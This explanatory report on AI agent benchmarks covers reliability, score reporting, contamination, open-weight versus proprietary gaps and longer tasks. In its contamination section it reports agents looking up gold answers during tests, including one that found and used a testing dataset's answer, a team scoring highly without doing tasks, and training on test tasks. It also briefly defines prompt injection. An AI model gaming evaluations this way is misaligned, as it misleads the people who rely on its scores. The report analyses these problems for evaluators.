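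Models' accuracy has improved much faster than their consistency. According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The tracker suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a problem, so they vary more in which one they try.

The researchers also used GPT-4o to reword each question in five ways, which should not matter, and compared the agents' accuracy on the original and reworded questions. One agent kept its full accuracy, while another kept only 66% of its original accuracy. A third kept 77%, falling from 68.5% to about 53%.

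Some of these losses may come from the paraphrases, which could drop a detail that the exact match depends on. But sensitivity to phrasing still matters in practice, because people word the same request differently.

The agents coped much better with technical problems. When tools were made to fail or return errors with a probability of 20%, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy.

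Asking the agents how confident they were did little to identify the unreliable answers. Depending on the agent, a correct answer got a higher confidence rating than a wrong one 57% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most accurate agent had the lowest result, so a user who checked only its least confident answers would still miss many of its mistakes.

### What to publish with a score

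A percentage and the name of a model are not enough to compare two results. A score report should include:

- **The tasks:** the benchmark's edition and revision, and how many tasks the agent attempted. OSWorld's maintainers accept either 361 or 369 tasks but ask testers to say which. An agent that passes 310 tasks scores 85.9% out of 361, but 84.0% out of 369 if the eight skipped tasks count as failures.
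- **The model:** its exact version, the reasoning setting, and the date of the test, since a provider may change the model later.
- **The harness:** its code version, what the model could see, which tools it had, whether it could run code, and which other models helped.
- **The limits:** the maximum number of steps, what counted as a step, and the average time and cost per task.
- **The attempts:** the number of complete runs, their average and standard deviation, and whether the agent could retry a task or choose among several attempts. A pass@*k* score should appear next to the single-attempt score.
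- **The individual results:** whether the agent passed each task in each run.

Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld list has columns for the step limit, the number of runs, access to code and the use of several attempts. It is much more informative than a typical product announcement, but it has no column for the task revision or the reasoning setting.

Publishing the result of each task in each run would add the most for the least effort, because every tester already has this data. Other people could then compare two agents task by task, measure consistency across runs, and recalculate the score without the defective tasks.

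## Leaked answers and training on the test tasks

An agent may pass tasks because it had access to the answers or had practiced the same tasks, and even a full record of which tasks it passed doesn't show whether this happened. Researchers call this contamination, and it can arise in three ways. A model's training data may include the test questions and their answers. An agent with web access may find a copy of an answer while working on the question. Or a developer may train an agent in the same apps and on the same task templates that are later used to test it.

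All four benchmarks publish enough material for at least one of these to happen.

| Benchmark | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | All questions, plus the answers and written solutions for the 165 validation questions | The 301 test answers |
| OSWorld | Instructions, setup scripts, graders and gold files | Nothing |
| AndroidWorld | The code for every template and grader | Nothing, but the details of each task change |
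| GTA | Queries, reference answers and reference tool chains | Nothing |

A leaked answer helps an agent most on GAIA and GTA, where it often has to repeat only a few words. On OSWorld, an agent that has seen the gold spreadsheet must still produce a file that matches it. Epoch AI rates OSWorld's contamination risk as medium. AndroidWorld has few fixed answers to leak, so the main concern is training on its templates.

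To download GAIA's questions, people must agree not to repost them anywhere search engines can index. On the leaderboard page, GAIA's maintainers also ask developers not to train on the validation set. These rules work only if everyone follows them.

### Answers in the training data

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders must look for signs of contamination in a model's behavior. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) compares the scores of base models, which have completed only the first and largest stage of training, on well-known tests and on "anti-hack" versions of those tests. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the ERNIE-5.5-Flash base model's score fell from 100% to 3.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fell by less than nine points.

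ERNIE still scored 78.7% on the anti-hack version of HumanEval+, which has the same programming problems as HumanEval but stricter checks, so it can write programs. It most likely collapsed on HumanEval because it had learned the published test in a particular form. HumanEval is much older than the four agent benchmarks, but GAIA's validation answers have also been online since 2023.

Another method is to take away an agent's tools and see what it can still answer. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-search questions. GPT-5.5 answered up to 28% of them without web access, while a group of open-weight models averaged 1.5%. But this method can't distinguish leaked answers from ordinary knowledge, and the paper attributes GPT-5.5's result to its extensive knowledge.

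Developers can search their own data for test questions. The company Leni draws on messages from users of its assistant for training. Dastidar searched 30,104 of these messages for long runs of words that also appear in any of 365 test items. The four messages that matched contained two GAIA validation questions and one problem from another benchmark, which people testing the product had typed in. Two questions can change a GAIA validation score by at most 1.2 points, but test questions can get into training data by accident this way.

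### Answers found during the test

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a paper by a Princeton team, reports eight cases in which an agent found a gold answer during a test on AssistantBench, which requires web research much as GAIA does. The agents found the answers either on Hugging Face or in a research paper. The team used a language model to read agents' logs from three benchmarks and checked samples of its findings by hand.

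In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was looking for the closest place to eat near a state park that was still open at 11 p.m. on Wednesdays. It found a dataset with the same question and the answer "McDonald's", and noted that the dataset seemed to be for testing AI systems. It then searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm the answer. Some agents ignored the answers they found, including GPT-4.1, which saw one in the summary of a paper and decided not to use it.

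The paper describes agents searching for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task. But in at least one of its examples, the agent seems to have found the benchmark by accident, when it searched Google for the dog genome files its question asked about and one result was a Hugging Face page containing the question. The team did not inspect its GAIA logs in this way, so the eight cases don't show how often this happens on GAIA.

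Pang and colleagues measured the effect on BrowseComp scores. They identified attempts in which an agent reached a page that matched the test question, then blocked such pages and compared the results. The number of points that leaks add to a score is

inflation = *ℓ* × (*a*₁ − *a*₂)

where *ℓ* is the share of attempts with a leak, *a*₁ is the agent's accuracy on those attempts when the pages are available, and *a*₂ is its accuracy on them when the pages are blocked. For an agent called Agents-A1, 11.2% of attempts had a leak, and blocking the pages lowered its accuracy on them from 91.6% to 46.5%. Its overall score therefore fell by 0.112 × 45.1 = 5.1 points, from 63.4% to 58.3%. Four other agents lost between 0.1 and 2.7 points.

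Pang and colleagues stood to benefit from this result, because the block moved Agents-A1 from just above their own agent to just below it. But Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found effects of a similar size, up to 4%, on medical and science questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Their agent could retrieve the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in one old medical exam set that many websites have copied.

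If leaks affected GAIA's validation set as much as they affected Agents-A1, they would raise a score by about five points, or eight questions. That could easily change which of two agents ranks higher, but it could not explain the rise in the best GAIA score from 15% to 93%, especially since the 93% comes from the test set, whose answers are private.

### Training on the tasks used for scoring

Training on a benchmark's tasks isn't necessarily cheating. Rawles and colleagues designed AndroidWorld's random parameters partly so that developers could generate training tasks. *UI-Voyager* (2026) describes a phone agent, based on a small Qwen model, that was trained on more than 7,000 tasks from AndroidWorld and then tested on the benchmark's 116 tasks. The AGI Research Team trained its OSAgent on a mixture of synthetic and OSWorld tasks, and reports a score of 76.26% on OSWorld, which it describes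 as superhuman. To the extent that the training tasks included the test tasks, the score measures how well OSAgent learned them and is weak evidence of how it would do on others.

*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (Tran, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested how well phone agents cope when the tasks or the apps change. It used 52 new task templates, such as adding a city to the world clock, and 48 based on AndroidWorld's tasks. It ran both sets in AndroidWorld's own apps and in 41 other apps that do the same jobs. The table shows success rates for some of the 13 agents tested.

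| Agent | AndroidWorld templates, original apps | New templates, original apps | AndroidWorld templates, new apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Voyager | 53.9% | 23.2% | 28.6% |
| MAI-UI-8B | 42.5% | 39.8% | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1% | 79.0% | 52.1% |
| Average of all 13 | 46.0% | 45.2% | 32.7% |

UI-Voyager's success rate fell by 31 points when the task templates changed but the apps stayed the same. The other 12 agents averaged 45.3% on the AndroidWorld templates and 47.0% on the new ones, so the new templates were not harder in general. This is strong evidence that UI-Voyager had learned AndroidWorld's particular tasks more than how to use the apps.

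Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on the new templates, but 29 when the apps changed. The reason for the larger drop is less clear, because every agent did worse in the new apps, which may be harder to use, and outsiders don't know which apps Google used in training. Whatever the reason, an AndroidWorld score is a poor guide to how well an agent will do in apps outside the benchmark.

Training on some AndroidWorld tasks can also help with others. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) used 26 tasks for training and kept 30 for testing, including some in apps that were not part of the training tasks. Wizwand's page of collected results, *Agentic Mobile Interaction on AndroidWorld unseen tasks (test)*, lists scores of 16.7% for the model before training, 21.9% after training with a common method, and 36.7% after training with the paper's method. Memorizing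 the 26 training tasks would not have produced this improvement.

Developers who use OSWorld for training also differ in how carefully they separate training tasks from test tasks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) always tests on tasks that did not supply its training examples. *ComputerSD* uses 222 of the 361 tasks for both training and testing, and keeps the other 139 for a separate test. *Dyna-Think* (2025) trains on OSWorld tasks altered enough that the steps for the original task would not complete the new one, though its agent still practices in the same programs. An OSWorld percentage alone doesn't show which of these methods a developer used.

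### Scores above the ceiling

A very high score can be a reason to look for contamination. If a benchmark marks correct work as wrong on 10% of its tasks, an agent that does everything correctly can score at most 90%. OSWorld has about that share of defective tasks, and the best verified score that Yutori lists for it is slightly higher, at 90.2%. If GAIA's test set had the same defect rate as its validation set, 16.4%, the limit would be 83.6%, but the best score is 93.4%.

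An agent that also fails some of the sound tasks has to pass even more of the defective ones to reach these scores. Let *q* be its success rate on the sound tasks and *a* the share of defective tasks that it passes anyway. Its score *m* is then

*m* = *q*(1 − *d*) + *ad*

and therefore

*a* = (*m* − *q*(1 − *d*)) / *d*

| Benchmark | Best score (*m*) | Defective tasks (*d*) | Defective tasks passed if *q* = 100% | Defective tasks passed if *q* = 95% |
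|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 90.2% | 10% | 2% | 47% |
| GAIA (test set) | 93.4% | 16.4% | 60% | 85% |

AndroidWorld has the same puzzle. *MAPLE* (2026), a paper on a phone agent, reports design or grading problems in 13 of the 116 tasks. An agent that scores 97.4% fails only three tasks, so it must pass at least ten of those 13.

The 90.2% on OSWorld is not good evidence of contamination, because an agent could easily pass half of the defective tasks without it. Some of these tasks have graders that are too lax, but those graders also accept correct work, so they don't lower the maximum achievable score. XLANG Lab has also kept repairing tasks, and an agent can guess correctly what an ambiguous instruction means.

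The GAIA score is harder to explain. The test set is probably not much cleaner than the validation set, because its questions went through the same checks and relied on web pages of the same age. Repeated submissions may have helped the top entry, which is labelled "v22", since developers can keep the changes that raise the score even if they can't see the answers. Guessing correctly what an annotator meant may also have helped.

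Pang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the 103 text-only validation questions with software that blocks known sources of leaked answers. The model scored 93.1%, which suggests that agents can match many of the recorded answers without looking them up. If these questions had the usual defect rate, about 17 would be defective, and the model must have passed about ten of them. Either many of the defects don't prevent an agent from finding the recorded answer legitimately, or the model had learned some of the answers in training.

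Checking an agent's answers on individual defective tasks would be a better test for contamination than comparing total scores. For example, an agent that answered 24.93, the wrong gold answer in OSWorld's "medium price" task, must have either made the same mistake as the annotator or obtained the answer. One match could be a coincidence, but matching several answers that were wrong from the start would be strong evidence of contamination.

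*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in April 2026 researchers at Berkeley scored about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld without doing the tasks. This does not show that any system on the leaderboards did the same.

### Remedies and their limits

GAIA keeps its test answers private, which is the most direct protection because an agent can't look up or memorize an unpublished answer. But this also prevents outsiders from checking the answers for errors. Developers run the agents themselves and submit only the answers and, optionally, a record of the reasoning, so the maintainers can't reliably confirm that an agent worked without human help.

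Giving a task new parameters, as AndroidWorld does, stops an agent from passing by repeating a recorded sequence of taps, but it doesn't make the task unfamiliar. An agent that has practiced sending texts in Simple SMS Messenger thousands of times has an advantage even if the phone number and message are new. Measuring how well an agent handles unfamiliar work requires new templates and apps.

Some researchers filter web searches. *MCP-Flow* (2025) removes words such as "GAIA" and "HuggingFace" from an agent's queries. This filter would not have stopped the agent that found its question by searching for dog genome files, because its query didn't mention the benchmark. Pang and colleagues also filter the search results and block the pages themselves, which is more effective but can miss copies on unexpected websites.

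Published transcripts let other people see whether an agent looked up an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that benchmark designers can't anticipate every shortcut, so somebody has to read the transcripts. Xie and colleagues already publish them for verified OSWorld runs. However, a transcript can't show whether a model remembered an answer from its training. Publishing transcripts can also leak answers, since Pang and colleagues found agents reading earlier agents' solutions online.

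Central runs, like those by OSWorld's maintainers, make it harder for developers to alter the tasks or report only their best result, but they don't correct for what a model learned before the test. Princeton's *GAIA Benchmark* page has central runs with downloadable transcripts, but they use the 165 validation questions, so a model that had memorized those answers would still have an advantage.

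## What the scores say about open-weight and proprietary models

Anyone can download the parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, whereas a proprietary model is available only through its developer's service. A company can run an agent built on an open-weight model on its own computers, so screenshots of its email stay on those computers, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. How far open-weight models score below proprietary ones depends on the benchmark and on whether both were tested in the same setup.

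### Weights, data and harness

"Open" can refer to the weights, the training data or the harness. The research institute Ai2 released its web-browsing agents, MolmoWeb 2, with their training data and code, according to WATTBA's *Ai2 deelt het complete recept van een AI-agent die zelf websites bedient* (2026). Most open-weight agents are less open than that. H Company, which specialises in computer-use agents, published the weights of Holo3-35B-A3B but describes its training data only in outline. Agent S3's developers published the harness code but ran it with GPT-5, a proprietary model.

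Alibaba's Qwen family includes both open-weight and proprietary models, so the family name isn't enough to classify a model. LM Studio lists Qwen3.8-27B under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Qwen 3.7 Plus appears to be available only as a service, so it counts as proprietary here.

The largest Qwen model is harder to classify. Alibaba (2026) launched Qwen3.8-Max as a hosted service in August and promised to release the weights the following week. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the weights come with a custom licence. Qwen, the Alibaba team that develops the models, describes the downloadable version as text-only and offers image input only in the hosted one, so someone who downloads the weights can't use them to operate a computer from screenshots.

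Similarly, H Company published the weights of the 35-billion-parameter Holo3 under the Apache 2.0 license but offers the 122-billion-parameter version through its own service.

### The gap on OSWorld-Verified

The official OSWorld-Verified list is the best place to compare open-weight and proprietary models, because the benchmark's maintainers run most of the agents themselves. The table includes only models that ran with a limit of 100 steps and without a framework, accessibility tree or separate code channel. For each date, it gives the best result up to then in the list that Yutori reproduces.

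| Date | Best proprietary model | Best open-weight model | Proprietary lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, 41.4% | OpenCUA-32B, 34.8% | 6.6 points |
| 31 October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | OpenCUA-72B, 45.0% | 17.9 points |
| 31 January 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 62.9% | Kimi K2.5, 63.3% | −0.4 points |
| 30 April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 72.1% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | −8.3 points |
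| 7 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 86.0% | Holo3-35B-A3B, 80.4% | 5.6 points |

The January result is a tie, but Holo3's lead in April is probably too large to be luck. That lead lasted until 9 July, when Meta's proprietary Muse Spark 1.1 scored 80.7%. Fable 5 then took a clear lead. The next open-weight models are probably MiniMax M3, with 75.2%, and Kimi K2.6, with 73.1%. MiniMax usually publishes its models' weights, but the table is the same whether or not M3 is open-weight, because Holo3 scored higher.

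Open-weight models have trailed proprietary ones by only a short time. After the maintainers tested each Claude model, an open-weight model passed its score in about two months for Sonnet 4, three months for Sonnet 4.5 and six weeks for Sonnet 4.6. These intervals run from test to test, so they leave out the time between a model's release and its test. Counted from the dates in Anthropic's version names, Sonnet 4's lead over open-weight models lasted four and a half months and Sonnet 4.5's lasted four.

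The October gap may also be overstated. DeepMiner-Mano-72B scored 53.9% that month, and counting it as open-weight would shrink the gap to nine points.

However, the list leaves out many of the best proprietary models. Among models run without a framework, it includes none from Google, and the latest from OpenAI is o3, from 2025. The proprietary column therefore mostly shows Anthropic's progress, and the lead over open-weight models may have been larger at any of these dates than the list shows.

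Holo3's lead in the spring probably holds despite this objection. H Company's March announcement, *Holo3* (2026), compared the 122-billion-parameter version with GPT-5.4 and the Claude 4.6 models and reported that it scored highest, at 78.85%. The announcement gave the smaller model's score as 77.8%. The official result for the smaller model was slightly higher, although outside tests often produce lower scores than developers report.

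### Results since August 2026

The list ends on 7 August. The most important open-weight result since then is Qwen's own report of 84.3% for Qwen3.8-27B, which would put it 1.7 points behind Fable 5 and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. Qwen gives no step limit for this score. Its figure for Qwen 3.7 Plus, 73.3%, matches the official one, which is mildly reassuring, although Qwen may have copied it.

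A user of the smaller Qwen3.5-9B got a far lower OSWorld score than the published one and asked Qwen for its settings on Hugging Face. The user had set a limit of 15 steps, which could explain much of the difference, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 20 points when its limit fell from 100 to 15. But without Qwen's settings, nobody outside Qwen can tell how much of the shortfall comes from the step limit.

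If Qwen3.8-27B's score of 84.3% holds up, open-weight models caught up with the best verified proprietary model within weeks. If it would score ten points lower when tested by the benchmark's maintainers, Holo3 is still the best open-weight model with a verified score, and open-weight models trail the best proprietary model by at least 5.6 points. A single run by the maintainers would show which is true.

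H Company released another candidate, Holo4, in September and offers the weights of both sizes for download. Tencent followed in November with Hy4, which has 770 billion parameters. Dotson (2026) reports in *Tencent releases Hy4, a powerful frontier AI model* that it is the company's first model that can use a computer.

### The gap on AndroidWorld

Most published AndroidWorld scores come from the models' developers, who use different setups. Google ran Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with screenshots only, the default step limit and one random seed, and reported 69.7% in October 2025. H Company reported 85.1% for Holo4-27B, averaged over several runs in its own harness. LLM Reference lists these scores side by side, but we can't tell from them how far open-weight models are ahead of or behind Google's, because the setups differ and the models are almost a year apart.

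In Qwen's own comparison, Qwen3.8-27B scored 81.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 62.0%. The comparison includes no details of the setup, and nearly all the agents that Lim and colleagues tested scored lower than their developers had reported, so the 20-point lead may not be reproduced in a different harness.

Tests that ran both kinds of model in the same environment have found different gaps. Lim and colleagues measured 66.4% for GUI-Owl-1.5-8B, an open-weight model for operating phones and computers, and 65.5% for Gemini Flash 3.5. The two effectively tied, even though Gemini was handicapped by a prompt written for another model. But when Tran and colleagues ran AndroidWorld's templates, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 27 points higher than UI-Voyager and 39 points higher than MAI-UI-8B.

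The choice of proprietary model explains much of this disagreement. Google's Flash models are cheaper and faster than its larger Pro models. A small open-weight model can match a cheap proprietary model on phone tasks, but the small open-weight models that Tran and colleagues tested were far behind a strong proprietary model. A fair test of the current gap would run Holo4-27B and the latest proprietary models in the same harness, with several seeds.

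### Why small models do well here

Holo3-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, while Tencent's Hy4 uses 49 billion. Small models like Holo3 can compete on OSWorld because of what the tasks require and how developers can train for them.

Most of the tasks are short and need little knowledge of specialised subjects such as chemistry or law, so the extra facts that a larger model can store are of limited use. The median OSWorld task takes a person six actions, and many of the options are visible on the screen. The agent has to find the right menu, click in the right place and detect when something has gone wrong.

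These skills also suit automatic training. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks whose success can be checked quickly, and a program can check the state of a website or a file. H Company uses coding agents to build imitation business websites from scratch, along with tasks for them and scripts that verify the results. It also trains Holo3 on navigation examples made from human and generated instructions, and alters the scenarios to expose the model to unexpected situations.

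Specialised training also builds on existing general models. H Company fine-tuned Holo3 from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, according to its *Holo3 35B A3B*, so Alibaba had already paid for the general abilities. The GUI-Owl models similarly build on Qwen3-VL, according to X-PLUG's *GUI-Owl 1.5*.

In the outside test by Lim and colleagues, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B scored 12 points higher on AndroidWorld than Qwen3-VL-8B, which gives a rough idea of how much the extra training can add. The two models are the same size, but their prompts may have differed.

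Better training can raise general models' scores by even more. Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scored 20 points higher on OSWorld-Verified than Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of parameters and scored 63.9%.

### Whether they keep their rank on other tasks

If Qwen3.8-27B were almost as able as Fable 5, the two should also score close together on other kinds of work. The table compares them using Qwen's published results. It also includes the hosted version of Qwen3.8-Max, to help separate the effect of size from that of open weights. All scores are percentages.

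| Benchmark | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Max | Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5's lead over the 27B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (desktop tasks) | 84.3 | No score | 86.0 | 1.7 points |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.2 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 3.4 points |
| CoWorkBench (long office tasks) | 70.7 | 74.8 | 75.9 | 5.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 73.0 | 86.6 | 84.6 | 11.6 points |
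| SWE-bench Pro (programming) | 61.7 | 67.7 | 80.0 | 18.3 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 30.8 | 43.6 | 53.3 | 22.5 points |
| JobBench (professional tasks) | 33.4 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 24.0 points |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 42.2 | 56.6 | 70.0 | 27.8 points |

The small model is close to Fable 5 on OSWorld, but more than 20 points behind it on expert questions, professional tasks and one of the programming benchmarks.

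Some of this pattern comes from the benchmarks rather than the models. Two models that both score near the maximum can't be 25 points apart, and the gaps are generally larger on the harder benchmarks. The harness also sometimes differs between models. For example, Qwen ran the 27B model on DeepSWE in one harness, but ran the other two models in two harnesses and reported the higher score for each.

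Scores depend on a model's size as well as on whether its weights are open. Qwen3.8-Max makes up 20 of the 24 points on JobBench and slightly beats Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, though the two were run in different harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro it makes up only 6 of the 18 points. A company that can run a very large open-weight model therefore gives up much less than one that needs a small model, at least for text-only work.

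Qwen3.8-27B does better against an older proprietary model, Claude Opus 4.6. It leads by 11.6 points on OSWorld-Verified and 8.3 on SWE-bench Pro, but trails by 5.2 on Terminal-Bench and 9.2 on Humanity's Last Exam. It has arguably caught up with Opus 4.6 overall, but its OSWorld lead overstates how far ahead it is.

H Company provides less evidence about how Holo3 performs on other work. It wrote 486 tasks on imitation business software, and reports that Holo3 beat its competitors on the ones that involve a single application. It doesn't claim the same lead on the hardest tasks, which involve several applications. In one of these, the agent has to take equipment prices from a PDF, compare them with each employee's remaining budget, and email everyone an approval or rejection. H Company also trained Holo3 in environments of this kind, so even the single-application results favour its own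 model.

Holo3 scored 67% on AndroidWorld, well below its OSWorld result, and H Company raised this to 79.3% in the next version. According to The Context's *Holo3.1* (2026), the company explained that strong performance in one setting did not necessarily carry over to phones or to other harnesses. H Company's *Holo3.1* reports that the new version was also more than 25% better in the company's own browser product. This improvement suggests that the OSWorld score did not show how much Holo3 depended on its harness.

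In results from Tran and colleagues, two specialised models were tested on new templates in the same apps. UI-Voyager lost 31 points, but MAI-UI-8B lost less than three. Not every specialised model fails outside its benchmark, so a buyer has to test each one.

### Open models trained to use tools

Researchers have also trained small open-weight models to call tools and tested them on GTA and GAIA. *ReGRPO* (Zhang and Shou, 2026) compares three methods that use the same model, Qwen2-VL-7B, and the same tools, including ones for searching the web, reading files, answering questions about images and running Python.

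MAT-AGENT, the oldest method, generates practice tasks, runs the tools, and trains the model to imitate only the attempts that succeeded, which teaches it little about recovering from mistakes. SPORT has the model try different steps, uses a verifier to compare them, and trains the model to prefer the better ones, all without human labels.

ReGRPO trains models directly to recover from errors. Its developers introduce an error into a correct step, for example by changing a file path or asking about the wrong part of an image, and run the step to see what the tool returns. GPT-4o then writes a short diagnosis that gives the type of error, the evidence for it and a plan to fix it. The model learns to produce the diagnosis and the corrected step, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

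In one training example, the user wants to know how many calories are in a smoothie. In the spoiled step, the agent instead asks the image tool about the fruit and utensils on the table. The tool describes a cutting board and a banana, so the agent gets no error message. The diagnosis is that the description covers the wrong objects, and in the corrected step the agent asks about the glass.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini come from earlier work with a similar code-writing agent.

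| Model that controls the agent | Weights | Special training | GTA | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | None | 57.1% | 33.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | None | 57.7% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | None | 42.3% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | MAT-AGENT | 53.9% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | SPORT | 60.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Open | ReGRPO | 67.7% | 23.4% |

Training more than doubled the open model's GAIA score and added 25 points on GTA. The best version beats GPT-4o on GTA by about 11 points but trails it on GAIA by 10. Each gap is about two standard errors, so neither is certain, but the contrast fits the difference in tasks. GTA's tasks usually need two or three calls to familiar tools, and practice with those tools helps a lot. GAIA's questions require longer searches in unpredictable sources, where a stronger general model has a larger advantage.

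The open model had special training and GPT-4o did not, so the GTA result shows that training can make up for a weaker model, not that open models are better at using tools. ReGRPO also uses GPT-4o to write its training material, so some of the open model's ability came from a closed model.

GPT-4o is also an old model. As a code-writing agent, GPT-5 scored 60.9% on GTA, which the 7-billion-parameter ReGRPO model appears to beat. But GPT-5 outscored GPT-4o by 26 points on GAIA, which would put it far ahead of all three open agents there. The two benchmarks would therefore rank GPT-5 and the ReGRPO model in opposite orders.

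### How their scoring differs from the originals

Nearly all the GTA scores in the table match whole numbers of correct answers out of 156, so they seem to leave out the subjective queries. They are therefore not comparable with the 46.6% that Wang and colleagues reported for GPT-4, although Zhang and Shou print both in the same column. ReGRPO's score doesn't match a whole number, so it may be an average over several runs.

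Zhang and Shou mention GTA's required phrases but not its forbidden ones when they describe the grading rule. The omission matters in one of their own examples, where a user wants one salad and one sandwich from a menu for no more than 10.9 yuan in total. The required phrases are "Garden Green Salad" and "Toast", and the right choice costs 10.90. An agent that chose the salad and French Toast would go over the limit, at 13.90, but its answer would still contain both phrases, so only a forbidden phrase could catch the mistake.

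The GAIA scores come from the 165 public validation questions rather than the private test set, so they are not comparable with the official leaderboard. MAT-AGENT's scores correspond to 14 of 53 correct answers at Level 1, 13 of 86 at Level 2 and 1 of 26 at Level 3, or 28 in total.

Some of the published GAIA averages also don't match the scores for each level. Zhang and Shou report an average of 18.9% for a version trained by reinforcement learning without the written diagnoses, but its scores on the three levels imply about 21.9%. The published averages put the full method more than four points ahead of this version. If the level scores are right, the gap is little more than one point.

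### Why GAIA's leaderboard cannot rank model types

CustomGPT.ai's winning GAIA agent uses models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its score measures the whole system, and nobody has published a score for the same harness with only open-weight models, so the result doesn't show that proprietary models are ahead.

Some OSWorld systems combine proprietary and open-weight models, so their scores can't be credited to either type alone. OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% by itself with a limit of 100 steps. A framework that pairs it with Jedi-7B, a small open-weight model that locates things on the screen, scored 51.0%. The extra 28 points can't be credited to open weights in general, since Jedi-7B doesn't plan the work, and the whole 51.0% can't be counted as o3's ability. A test of model types has to keep the rest of the system fixed and replace one model at a time.

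The few GAIA results that compare models in the same harness are old or incomplete. Among 2025 models in Princeton's Generalist harness, the open-weight DeepSeek V3 was 13 points behind GPT-4.1 and 38 behind Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro correctly answered 93.1% of 103 text-only validation questions in the test by Pang and colleagues, so an open-weight model can now reach very high GAIA scores with good tools. That validation set leaves out questions with images and other files, and its answers are public, so the result doesn't show that V4-Pro would match the leaders on the test set.

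### How large the gap really is

The best evidence for a small gap is Holo3's verified score. Anyone can download the model, its score comes from two central runs, and for eleven weeks no proprietary model on the list beat it without a framework. Open-weight models had caught up with earlier leaders within a few months, usually with fewer resources. Price also favors them. H Company charges about 8 cents for an average AndroidWorld task with Holo4-27B, and customers can also run the model themselves. For short, routine tasks in ordinary software, a five-point difference on OSWorld would hardly justify a much more expensive model.

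Two features of the benchmarks may hide a larger gap, however. The first is that faulty tasks make strong agents look more alike. If 10% of OSWorld's tasks were defective and both Fable 5 and Holo3 failed all of them, Fable 5's overall failure rate of 14.0% would include only 4.0 points of genuine failures, and Holo3's 19.6% would include 9.6. Holo3 would then make more than twice as many real mistakes, a bigger difference for users than the 5.6-point gap in published scores suggests. The true ratio is uncertain because both agents probably pass some defective tasks.

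A small difference in reliability grows when an agent does many tasks in a row. Z Potentials' *深度｜a16z对谈OpenAI产品负责人* (2026), which reports an interview with the heads of OpenAI's computer-use product, describes the difference between 97% and 99% reliability as small but crucial. An agent will complete 20 independent tasks without a failure 54% of the time at 97% reliability and 82% of the time at 99%. The same article credits OpenAI's Astra model with better resistance to prompt injection, in which text on a web page tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. None of the four benchmarks measures this resistance. OpenAI has an interest in drawing attention to qualities that set its product apart, but the arithmetic is correct, and an agent with access to someone's email does need to resist such attacks.

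Open-weight models have repeatedly matched or beaten proprietary ones on short on-screen tasks, which is convincing evidence that the gap there is small. The evidence for a small gap in professional work generally is much weaker. Fable 5 leads Qwen3.8-27B by 18 to 28 points in programming and on JobBench. These leads are too large to attribute to luck, yet they barely show in OSWorld scores.

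## Whether success on short tasks carries over to longer work

A person can finish most OSWorld tasks in a couple of minutes and most GAIA questions in under twenty minutes. Many jobs people would like to hand over to agents, such as filing an expense claim or editing a video, take an hour or more. Agents score much lower on such jobs, and some models that score similarly on short tasks score very differently on long ones.

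### OSWorld 2.0's longer tasks

XLANG Lab released a separate set of 108 longer desktop tasks in June 2026. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) estimate that a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours per task, 48 times as long as in the original benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original.

The tasks involve office software and specialised programs for video editing, engineering design and music notation. They also use 31 websites that XLANG Lab hosts itself, including imitations of Gmail, Slack and an online bank. Hosting the sites avoids the redesigns and visitor blocking that broke so many of the original Chrome tasks. In some tasks, a new email or chat message changes the requirements while the agent is working. In others, a model plays the user and answers any questions the agent asks.

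The grader inspects the end state, as in the original, but it tests an average of 27 checkpoints per task. The partial score for a task is

*s* = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ

where *c* is 1 if the agent met that checkpoint and 0 if not, and the weights *w* add up to 1. The agent completes the task only if *s* = 1. It can meet the checkpoints in any order.

Two people worked through every task before release, and several agents attempted it to expose loopholes and overly strict checks. If the maintainers correct a task, they publish a new numbered release and leave the old one unchanged. This answers Epoch AI's main objection to how they repaired the original OSWorld.

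### The same models on short and long tasks

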